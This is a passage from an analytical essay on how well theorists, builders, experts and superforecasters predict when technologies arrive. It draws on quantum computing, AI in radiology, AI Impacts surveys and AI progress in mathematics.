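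This supports Deutsch, who told Walker that past frequencies can be used as probabilities only when we have a good explanation of the process that produces them, and that otherwise they usually mislead. Nobody could explain why conjectures should be resolved at a rate of 1% a year, and the rate stopped being useful when people learned how to build machines that prove theorems. But a forecaster could have allowed for the possibility that the rate might change without knowing how those machines would work.

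### Can a probability express ignorance?

Many statisticians and philosophers would say that Deutsch sets too strict a standard for what counts as a probability. On the Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, given what they know. Someone who thinks 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if a machine arrives by 2036 gives that event a 30% chance. They need no theory of how anyone will build the machine. They only have to keep their probabilities consistent with each other and revise them when they learn something.

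The physicist Sean Carroll defended this view when he interviewed Deutsch in *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*. Physicists have several theories of dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together, and they must decide which experiments to fund and whom to hire. Carroll asked how they could do this without some idea of how likely each theory is.

Deutsch answered that the Bayesian system "does not allow you not to know something". Someone who has no idea whether we live in an alien simulation must still choose a number, and he thinks 0.5 is as meaningless as 0.99. He added that the best experimental result is one that nobody foresaw, in which case nobody foresaw its probability either. He therefore thinks funders should compare how well the theories explain things and which experiments offer the best prospects of new knowledge. But it is hard to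 see how funders could judge those prospects without some view of how likely the experiments are to succeed.

He also relies on a theorem that Popper and David Miller proved in the 1980s. For example, the theory that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads has a probability of 25%, which rises to 50% once the first toss is heads. Popper and Miller identified the part of the theory that goes beyond this evidence as the claim that *if* the first toss is heads, both are. The probability of that claim falls from 75% to 50%. They concluded that evidence never supports the part of a theory that goes beyond it. Some critics replied that the consequences that become less probable are not the interesting ones. Whoever is right, the theorem is about whether evidence can support a theory. It does not rule out giving a probability to a coin toss, or to the arrival of a machine by 2036.

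Bayesians can also point out that probabilities can be tested even when no explanation lies behind them. If a forecaster is well calibrated, her probabilities deserve some trust. When Walker asked Deutsch about the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large tests of this kind, Deutsch said he did not know the research. Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, a good score on questions about next year's elections may be weak evidence that she can predict inventions decades away, and very few people have a long enough record on those.

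Bayesians and Deutsch interpret the betting on P versus NP differently. Before the Riemann proof, prices on real-money prediction markets implied about a 5% chance that someone would settle the problem before 2028. Within about a week, they implied more than 50%. A Bayesian would say that the bettors had learned something important about what AI could do and updated their estimate, perhaps by too much, as Zvi thought. Deutsch would say that if one discovery can raise a probability tenfold, the earlier figure measured only the bettors' ignorance of that discovery.

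A Bayesian could accept that description and still want a probability. The engineer who gives her machine a 50% chance of being built by 2036 has to decide this year whether to hire staff, before she knows how to build it. Popper's argument gives her good reason to leave the design open and make her range of dates wide, but if Deutsch is right, she has no sound way to decide how wide.

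## Why might specialists in theory be poor judges of timing?

People who want to know when a future machine will arrive usually ask an expert, often a specialist in theory who understands the principles of a technology but does not build it. Theorists can often explain whether the machine is possible, what it would need and which step is still missing. But the date also depends on manufacturing, budgets, rival teams and secrets, and theorists learn little about those from their work. The difference between knowing whether a machine is possible and knowing when it will arrive is easiest to see in quantum computing, where theorists answered their main question thirty years ago.

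### What the theory settled

In the mid-1990s theorists worked out how a quantum computer with faulty qubits could correct its own errors as it runs. By late 1996, according to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), they had firmly established that a noisy quantum computer could efficiently do the work of a perfect one, as long as the noise was not too strong or too strongly correlated. Many of them were then convinced that someone could eventually build a powerful quantum computer. But error correction remained a "playground for theorists" for decades, and experimenters can only now run informative demonstrations.

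The theory also gave experimenters a target. In *And yet quantum computing continues to progress*, Scott Aaronson put the accuracy of the best two-qubit operations at about 99.9%, and the accuracy at which error correction should become practical at about 99.99%. Experimenters still had to make errors ten times rarer and then keep them that rare in a machine with millions of qubits, and the theory didn't predict how long either would take.

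In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* (2025), Aaronson wrote that for a quarter of a century he had been confident of the principles of quantum computing but had said he did not know how many years it would take to build a quantum computer or which kind of hardware would succeed first. People kept asking why he now said useful machines might be imminent when he had said a decade earlier that they were not. A friend compared this to asking him to explain why his age had changed from 35 to 45.

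He does revise his expectations when experimenters surprise him. At the end of 2023, he wrote in *Staggering toward quantum fault-tolerance* that a new result already went beyond what he had expected that year. Although he had followed the field closely, he underestimated how much it would progress in twelve months.

### What else the date depends on

Some obstacles appear only in real hardware. Craig Gidney, a specialist in quantum error correction, gave an example in the comments on Aaronson's post. In one test described in a paper, errors stopped getting rarer at about one in a million, apparently because cosmic rays and similar events were disturbing the chip. A design change then lowered this floor to about one in ten billion. Another experiment in the same paper had an error rate of about one in a thousand, which would have hidden even the original problem. Gidney thinks the expected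 errors may still be hiding other surprises. A theorist can prove that error correction works in principle without knowing how long it will take to find such faults.

The date also depends on how badly managers and investors want a quantum computer. In April 2026, Aaronson reported that the companies racing to build one had no plans to slow down while everyone else replaced their encryption. He said they reason that somebody will build it anyway, and that it is better for mostly American companies to do so openly than for Chinese or Russian intelligence to do so in secret. A theorist cannot work out from physics how long a company will keep funding the work.

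The number of teams matters too. Suppose three companies are working on different designs, and each has a 30% chance of finishing by 2030. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finishes is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three are waiting for a solution to the same problem, it could be as low as 30%. An employee of one company could correctly say that her own machine will probably miss 2030, and her listener could wrongly conclude that all the companies probably will.

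Secrecy can hide progress from outside theorists as well as from the public. In February 1939 the physicists Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner published their explanation of nuclear fission in *Nature*. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and sent the result only through military channels. Aaronson expects that the people who estimate how large a quantum computer must be to break codes will also stop publishing. He wrote in December 2025 that, for all anyone knew, they might already have stopped.

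### A date on other people's authority

On 29 April 2026 Aaronson reported that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware and error correction were telling him that a machine able to break the encryption in use "ought to be possible by around 2029". He trusts their judgement on those topics above his own, but he added that they might be too optimistic and said, "I'm not a timing guy." He still warned his readers to start switching to quantum-resistant encryption.

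Because replacing encryption takes years, the warning is justified as long as nobody can safely dismiss 2029, even if that date proves wrong. Five months earlier, in *Quantum Investment Bros*, Aaronson had called it unwarranted to be nearly certain either that such a machine would arrive within three to five years or that today's encryption would survive the next five.

Aaronson's date of 2029 relies on hardware specialists, so it is not a second, independent estimate. For a reader who has already heard 2029 from those specialists, his repeating it is still useful evidence that a careful theorist finds them credible.

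Gidney forecast a better than 90% chance that, before 2030, at least one group would reduce errors to about one in a trillion for a common type of operation on error-corrected qubits. A machine could reach that milestone and still be too small to break any encryption, but people will be able to check the forecast because Gidney specified a milestone, a deadline and a probability.

### Why experience may not teach timing

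The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied people, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions quickly. Despite their opposite views of experts, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) about when to trust an expert's intuition. The expert must work in a regular environment, where the same signs tend to precede the same outcomes, and must have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus among researchers that expertise emerges only under particular conditions.

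Nurses who care for sick newborns meet these conditions. Some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, because they have seen many infants and learned which ones turned out to be ill. Stock traders do not meet them, because a share's price would already reflect anything that public information revealed about its future.

People who forecast a new technology get less feedback than traders, who see many results, because each technology arrives for the first time only once. A theorist who predicted in 1996 that a useful quantum computer was twenty years away had to wait until 2016 to find out that this was wrong, and that one result would hardly show how to date the next technology, which will have different obstacles.

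A theorist who is a poor judge of timing may still have excellent judgement about proofs. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found expertise among physicists and mathematicians, but they think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call "fractionated expertise". An auditor, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe and poor at noticing signs of fraud. Professionals find it hard to tell where their own skill ends, and feeling confident is a poor guide. Aaronson's remark about timing suggests that he knows the limits of his expertise, but it does not make the 2029 date any more reliable.

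The argument is weaker for a theorist who calculates a date from a measured trend, because Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition and this calculation needs little of it. Builders also lack feedback on the final date, since nobody has yet finished a code-breaking quantum computer, but they do get feedback on the stages. An engineer who expects a chip in March and receives it in September learns something about delays, and this may happen several times in a few years. That experience should help her judge how long the next stage will take, but it should help much less with a date decades away.

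### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was much more confident in 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself.

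Ten years later the United States had about 10% more radiologists but was short of them, and their average pay had reached $571,000. Residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. AuntMinnie's (2026) figures for the following year add up to 1,239 places, of which the programmes filled 1,214. However, Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reported fewer applicants than the year before.

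Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the reading of scans, which was within his expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on much outside it. The prediction has held up better than the advice. As early as 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2026, according to Knowable Magazine, AI tools interpreted some images as well as trained radiologists and sometimes better.

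However, models that scored well on tests did not always do as well in hospitals. Mousa reports that a model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that were not in its training data. Most models look for a single finding in a single type of image. Regulators demand stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover it. The public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation.

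Hinton also misjudged the radiologist's job. Radiologists whom researchers followed at three hospitals in 2012 spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little besides read images, so the figure may be too low for the whole profession. But cheaper and faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists became much more productive. They kept their jobs, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

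Radiologists had also seen promising software disappoint. In the 1990s, trials suggested that computers could help them find breast cancer, and by 2010 they were using such programs on about 74% of American mammograms. Yet in a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. People who knew this history in 2016 had good reason to expect a long delay between successful tests and changes in hospitals. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert, says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the people predicting the end of his job "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

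Hinton now largely agrees. He clarified in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and according to The New Republic he put parity with radiologists another ten or fifteen years away. In June 2026, he said in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* that he had been "way early because I didn't understand enough". He had not allowed for the extra demand for scans, and he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not particularly like people and had found a job only interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

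In radiology, Hinton was in a theorist's position, even though he had built neural networks himself. He understood the method but knew little about putting it to use.

### An error in the other direction

Aaronson made the opposite mistake about AI. In *Quantum Investment Bros*, he admits that in 2015 he was confident that AI was decades away from passing a reasonable Turing test. To pass, a machine must hold a conversation well enough that a judge cannot tell it from a person. He compares his confidence with that of most physicists in 1938, who thought nuclear weapons were decades away.

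He describes such confidence as resting on the reasoning that a technology looks decades away unless somebody gathers all the parts that scientists have already demonstrated and scales them up "like a stark raving madman". In AI, companies did roughly that over the next few years. A theorist in 2015 could have understood neural networks well without guessing how much those companies would spend on them.

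Hinton expected change too soon because he didn't account for how hospitals work, and Aaronson expected it too late because he didn't account for how much effort people would put in. They could not have learned either of these from the principles of the technology.

### What theorists can add

Theorists can rule out some predictions. Aaronson complains that companies promote quantum computers for tasks such as recognising handwriting, with virtually no basis for expecting even larger quantum computers to outperform ordinary ones. He expects only modest benefits for optimisation and machine learning, and probably not soon. If he is right, an investor waiting for quantum computers to transform finance should doubt that they ever will, even if engineers meet their schedules.

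Theorists can also bring forward the date when a technology arrives, as they probably did in March 2026 when they cut the estimates of how many qubits a code-breaking quantum computer needs.

Theorists can also explain which signs of progress matter. Sceptics point out that the largest number a quantum computer has factored with the standard code-breaking method is still 15. Aaronson compares this objection to dismissing the atomic bomb project in 1944 because it had not yet produced even a tiny nuclear explosion. Error correction helps only once the hardware reaches a minimum accuracy, just as a bomb can explode only with a minimum amount of material. Someone who knows this will pay more attention to error rates than to the size of the numbers factored.

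### The cost of relying on builders

Builders know the most about the hardware, but many of them have products to sell, investors to reassure and schedules to defend. Aaronson wrote that progress in 2025 had led him to take companies' ambitious plans for 2028 or 2029 more seriously, because several kinds of hardware had passed 99.9% accuracy. In the same post he divided the industry into companies trying to solve the real technical problems and companies mainly selling shares and a story to small investors and governments, with almost no overlap between the two.

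Aaronson puts IonQ in the second group, though he says he deeply respects scientists who work there. He accuses the company, then worth about $17 billion, of wild misrepresentations to governments, such as the claim that quantum computers, unlike AI, won't hallucinate because they are deterministic. In response, an IonQ investor accused him of slander and promised to investigate him every day until his university fired him. Outsiders who want to defer to builders must first decide which builders to believe, and they may need a theorist's help to decide.

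Even honest builders can confuse a goal with a forecast. Aaronson did not name the people who gave him the 2029 date. If any of them work for companies that plan to finish by then, they may have given that date partly because they have promised to meet it.

The specialists who know the quantum computing industry best seem unwilling to rely on their own judgement of it. A commenter on Aaronson's post, writing as one of them, said that they hear the gossip and sometimes have confidential information, yet almost none of them bet money for or against quantum computing companies. Some may have other reasons for staying out, and betting on a company's shares is different from betting on when a machine will be built. Still, if they were sure of the dates, some would probably try to profit from knowing them.

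### Whom to ask about what

Anyone who asks when a technology will arrive is asking several smaller questions, and the best person to answer depends on the question.

| Part of the question | Whom to ask | Code-breaking quantum computer | AI that reads scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it possible, and what does it need? | A theorist | How many qubits, and how accurate? | How accurate could a model become with enough examples? |
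| How long will the next stage take? | A builder | When will this design keep errors low in a larger machine? | When will this model work at a second hospital? |
| Who else is trying, and with how much money? | Someone who follows the whole field | Which other designs might finish first? | Which companies can afford to test without a doctor? |
| When will people rely on it? | Users, regulators and insurers | When would an attacker have a machine to use? | When will hospitals let it sign a report? |

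A theorist's answer to the first question can rule out a date that is too early, if the machine needs something nobody can make yet, but it seldom gives a latest date. Builders can usually say more about the next two years than about the next twenty, and what they say about their own machine may not apply to their rivals' machines. Turning all the answers into a date requires estimating how likely each one is and how they affect each other, and neither proving theorems nor building chips gives much practice at that.

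## Do specialists date technologies better than other people?

So far, the case against theorists as judges of timing rests on a general account of how people acquire skill and on a few famous mistakes. A more direct test is to ask specialists and other people the same question and compare their accuracy. The few studies that have done this suggest that some knowledge of a subject helps a forecaster, but much more adds little. In AI, specialists have recently done better than outsiders, mainly because they expected faster progress and progress was fast.

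### Older comparisons of experts and novices

In *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, Armstrong (1980) reviewed studies from finance, psychology, medicine, sport and other fields, and concluded that expertise beyond a minimal level hardly improves predictions of change. In one experiment he describes, psychologists with doctorates, trainees and undergraduates listened to ten-minute interviews with three clients and predicted how each client would fill in personality tests. The trainees did as well as the psychologists, and both groups did better than the undergraduates.

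Two of Armstrong's other examples are closer to dating a technology. In one, twelve health professionals predicted how long 379 mental patients would stay in hospital. They were right between 63% and 86% of the time, and those with more experience in psychology were no more accurate. In the other, George Wise examined 1,556 predictions about technology and society published in the United States between 1890 and 1940, and found that people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do slightly better than outsiders. Armstrong points out that an advantage this small shows up only in large samples, so it gives little reason to trust any one expert.

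Armstrong suspects that experts stop looking for evidence that they are wrong. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist P. C. Wason, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule, and they try to discover it by proposing other sequences. The rule is only that the numbers increase. Most people guess something narrower, such as "add two each time", and then test only sequences that fit their guess, so only about a quarter find the rule. Physical scientists are just as prone to this mistake. Armstrong thinks people become less willing to use contrary evidence as they feel more expert. He advises hiring several inexpensive experts who have no stake in the outcome, preferably six to ten.

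Most of Armstrong's evidence concerns share prices and human behaviour, where a beginner can learn the basics quickly. Learning enough to judge a quantum computer might take years. Armstrong accepted that his theory might not hold in every field, but he thought experts should have to prove that it failed in theirs.

Philip Tetlock, then at the University of California, Berkeley, spent twenty years collecting predictions from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. *Beware Expert Predictions* (Journal of Accountancy, 2006) reports that the more specialised forecasters were less likely to be right. It is hard to know how far this applies to technology. Elections and recessions happen repeatedly, so Tetlock's experts had more past cases to learn from than anyone dating a new machine. But machines face stricter limits than governments do, because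 they must obey physics, and specialists know those limits.

Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* used two large Delphi surveys about technology, a German one from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998, and found that people who rated themselves as top experts on a topic tended to be too optimistic about it. Tichy attributes this to their involvement in the work and to their underestimating how hard it is to put a technology into practice and get people to adopt it. Hinton underestimated this difficulty in radiology. However, comparing top experts with less specialised ones can show only who was more optimistic, and judging whether anyone was too optimistic requires checking when the technologies arrived.

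### How wording moves AI researchers' dates

AI researchers have been giving dates for human-level AI for well over a decade. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes an early survey in which the typical respondent thought there was a 50% chance of it arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050.

In 2016, AI Impacts and its partners surveyed researchers who had published at two large AI conferences in 2015. They asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The median answers were about 45 years for every task and 121 years for every occupation.

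The two milestones are nearly the same. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can take over every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier. AI Impacts has asked both questions again in later rounds, and the forecast dates are still more than fifty years apart.

| Year of survey | Every task: 50% likely by | Every occupation: 50% likely by | Gap |
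|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2137 | about 76 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The survey's dates of 2042 and 2098 can differ without any individual researcher being inconsistent, because different people answered each question, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains. But people can quote either date, depending on whether they want to show that researchers expect human-level AI soon.

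The trend over time is more informative, because the wording stayed the same. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for the 2023 round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The date by which these researchers expected machines to be able to do every task was twelve years earlier than the date researchers had given the year before. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of those invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. If researchers had kept to their original date, it would have fallen by only eight years.

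Their dates had not always moved closer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that re-surveyed some of the 2016 respondents. After three more years of watching the field closely, they had, as a group, moved their 50% date for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076. The researchers in the 2024 round gave 2042, which is 34 years earlier.

In October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Nobody can score specialists' predictions for a milestone like this one when they disagree about whether it has already been reached.

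### AI forecasts that have come due

Some narrower predictions about AI have already been settled. They allow a comparison between specialists and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in scored forecasting tournaments and usually no special training in the subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, about half of them experts and half superforecasters. They spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks and related subjects, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

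One question was whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported that the experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. Lower scores are better. The experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, so the experts did better, but both groups did much worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. One question cannot settle who forecasts better, because events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve.

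Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had made some of the forecasts himself, compared more groups over a longer list of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Looking back over 18 months, he concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

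| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of expert human work | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
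| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so most people missed by more. Even *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues' scenario of very fast progress, had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But overall, events moved only 70–90% as fast as in that scenario.

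Todd's explanation of his errors has little to do with how AI works. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as a small step. On a steady exponential trend, a score can double from 10% to 20% in the same time it took to double from 2% to 4%. Anyone used to growth rates could have caught this second mistake without being an AI specialist.

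His favourable verdict on company leaders depends on a generous margin of error. He says a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to eighteen. Eighteen months is only a year late, but it is three times the predicted wait, proportionally the same error as predicting a machine in ten years and getting it in thirty. The 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used would allow a six-month forecast an error of just under two months.

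Stricter scoring gives the leaders a worse result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September 2026. Only one came true, the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The four that failed were Hinton's about radiologists and three with 2025 deadlines: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce. The Ledger deliberately chooses the most prominent predictions, and five is a tiny sample, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence about company leaders in general. The two results are compatible, because leaders can be roughly right about the pace and still miss most of their deadlines.

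### Mathematics, where almost everyone was too slow

In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, researchers also estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that their median date was about 2054, roughly 29 years away. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, less than two years after the survey, that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, after 88 hours of work by thousands of AI agents.

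Their dates are also hard to reconcile. In the same survey, researchers expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, twelve years before they expected machines to solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The answers may not strictly contradict each other, because no mathematician has solved the problem, so it isn't a task that people can already do. Still, few people would expect machines to surpass mathematicians at every part of their job and then need twelve more years to solve a famous problem. Many respondents had probably never compared the two questions.

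Experts who answered later were less far off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially in solving one, by 2040. The Navier–Stokes result came within about a year. A 60% chance by 2040 does not rule out 2026, so the experts were not simply wrong. If they thought success equally likely each year, as with the 20-sided die, a 60% chance over fifteen years implies about 6% in the first year. Todd had given AI a 7% chance by December 2027.

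Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Two people who each consult one expert may therefore get very different answers, which supports Armstrong's advice to ask several.

### Superforecasters change their minds

The superforecasters have since moved to earlier dates than the experts. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median dates of 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

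The institute also asked the same people about AI's effect on society twice, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale that compares AI with past technologies such as credit cards and electricity, the superforecasters raised their average estimate by 0.39 and the experts by 0.20, while the public's estimate barely changed. Todd's ranking therefore applies to forecasts from a particular period, and the order may already be different for forecasts made in 2026. Superforecasters may know less about AI than specialists, but they seem to revise their views more readily when they turn out to be wrong.

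Both groups may still be underestimating the speed of progress. When the institute began its survey, the longest tasks that AI could complete at that success rate took a human expert about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR, the organisation that runs the test, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

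The experts and superforecasters nearly agree on when AGI will arrive. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, but both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (half of 80%). Based on their other answers, the chance that AGI has arrived passes 50% in about 2057, which is their median date without that assumption and about seven years later than the 2050 figure.

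### Theorists on P versus NP

Gasarch (2002) asked other theoretical computer scientists when somebody would settle P versus NP, the central problem of their field. Of the 100 people who answered his poll, 79 responded to the question about the date. Five chose 2002 to 2009, and twelve chose 2010 to 2019. The problem is still open, so all seventeen were too early, and nobody can properly score the other 62 answers yet.

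Seventeen out of 79 is 22%. Hisano and Sornette later estimated that mathematicians have a 1% chance of settling a famous conjecture each year. At that rate, the chance of a solution between 2002 and 2019 would have been about 17%. The comparison is loose, because a theorist who names 2015 may not be sure of it, but it suggests that the theorists as a group were not wildly optimistic. They also did no better than someone who knew only how long famous conjectures usually stay open.

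Meanwhile, theorists became surer of the answer. *Guess Which Way?* (Lipton, 2024) reports that the share of respondents who believed P and NP are different rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among experts, it was 99% in 2019. The samples were small, with 100, 152 and 124 respondents, according to Computational Complexity's *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now* (2019). But theorists can evidently become almost certain of what a proof will show while learning very little about when anyone will find it.

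At least one specialist doubts that anyone can estimate when the P=NP problem will be settled. In *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (Lipton, 2020), co-author Ken Regan says the problem has been open for so long that the history of other conjectures no longer helps to predict the date. Lipton adds that theorists may be trying to prove the wrong answer, as they were with many earlier conjectures.

Forecasts for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, were too late. The proof came in 2026, when Metaculus users still expected it around 2035 and Tao around 2050, so a general forecasting site came closer than one of the world's best mathematicians. Two days after OpenAI announced its proof, the mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered even the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction".

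Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who is not a mathematician, was one of the few people to foresee progress on this scale. According to Todd, he predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was in a good position to know how fast the AI companies were moving. But any group of forecasters has a most optimistic member, and he may also just have been that person.

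### What a fast few years reward

Suppose three people forecast when a field will reach the same five milestones. The optimist predicts three years for each, the moderate ten and the pessimist thirty. If progress is fast and all five arrive after about four years, the optimist's forecast is closest every time, and if they take 25 years, the pessimist's is. Either person could get this perfect record without knowing anything about the field. Five correct calls are little better evidence of expertise than one, because the same rate of progress decided all of them.

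Todd's comparison doesn't show whether a group that did well had good evidence or was just hopeful. AI's scores in mathematics and programming, the length of the tasks it can complete and the revenue of the companies that sell it all rose quickly for related reasons, so a group that expected fast progress would have done well on every line of his table.

Scoring forecasts early also favours optimists, because until a long-range forecast's date arrives, it can only be proved wrong by the advance coming sooner than predicted. A forecast that a Millennium problem would be solved in 2054 could be proved wrong in 2026. But if someone predicts another advance for 2040 and it takes until 2070, nobody will know that the prediction was too early until 2040.

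The ranking also changes with the subject. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says he thinks the prediction that AI would improve very fast was clearly correct, but he sees little evidence yet in growth or jobs for the prediction that it would transform the world. Todd agrees that large effects on output and employment have not appeared, and most forecasters had not expected them by now. On those questions the cautious majority has been right so far. In fusion, where power plants have taken far longer than the people working on them hoped, the most cautious group might well rank first under the same kind of scoring.

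Tichy found top experts too optimistic and Todd found AI experts not optimistic enough, but in both cases the people most involved in the technology were the most optimistic. Anthropic's staff fit the same pattern. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of them expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Staff may know something the public doesn't, but people who expect a great deal from AI are also more likely to take a job at an AI company. The forecast won't help separate these explanations until 2030, and perhaps not even then. Involvement in a technology seems to make people expect it sooner, and whether this made their forecasts more accurate has depended on how fast the technology came.

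### Theorists and builders

Hardly any of this evidence compares theorists with builders. AI Impacts surveys people who publish at academic conferences, a group that includes both. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these conferences. Todd compares experts with company leaders, who control budgets and have products to sell, so a difference between the two groups might not come from practical experience.

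The closest comparison comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The interviews covered what would happen if AI took over AI research and began to improve itself. Nearly all the researchers agreed that this was possible, but they disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The comparison is limited because the sample is small, many academics also build AI systems, and the predictions have not been tested.

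The polls on P versus NP can't be used to compare theorists with builders, because in pure mathematics the people who understand a problem have usually been the ones trying to solve it. That began to change in 2026. Tao knew far more about the Riemann hypothesis than most people at AI companies, but people there knew what their unreleased models could do. His estimate is a good example of a theorist getting a date wrong because he lacked a builder's information, but it is only one example.

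The claim that theorists are especially bad at timing is therefore almost untested. The studies give some support to a weaker claim, that deep knowledge of a subject does little to help forecasters predict dates, but most of that evidence comes from fields other than technology. To test the claim about theorists, researchers would have to ask theorists and builders identically worded questions about the same milestones at the same time, and include technologies that end up arriving late.

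## What does a speaker claim by saying "I hope", "I would be surprised" or "it will"?

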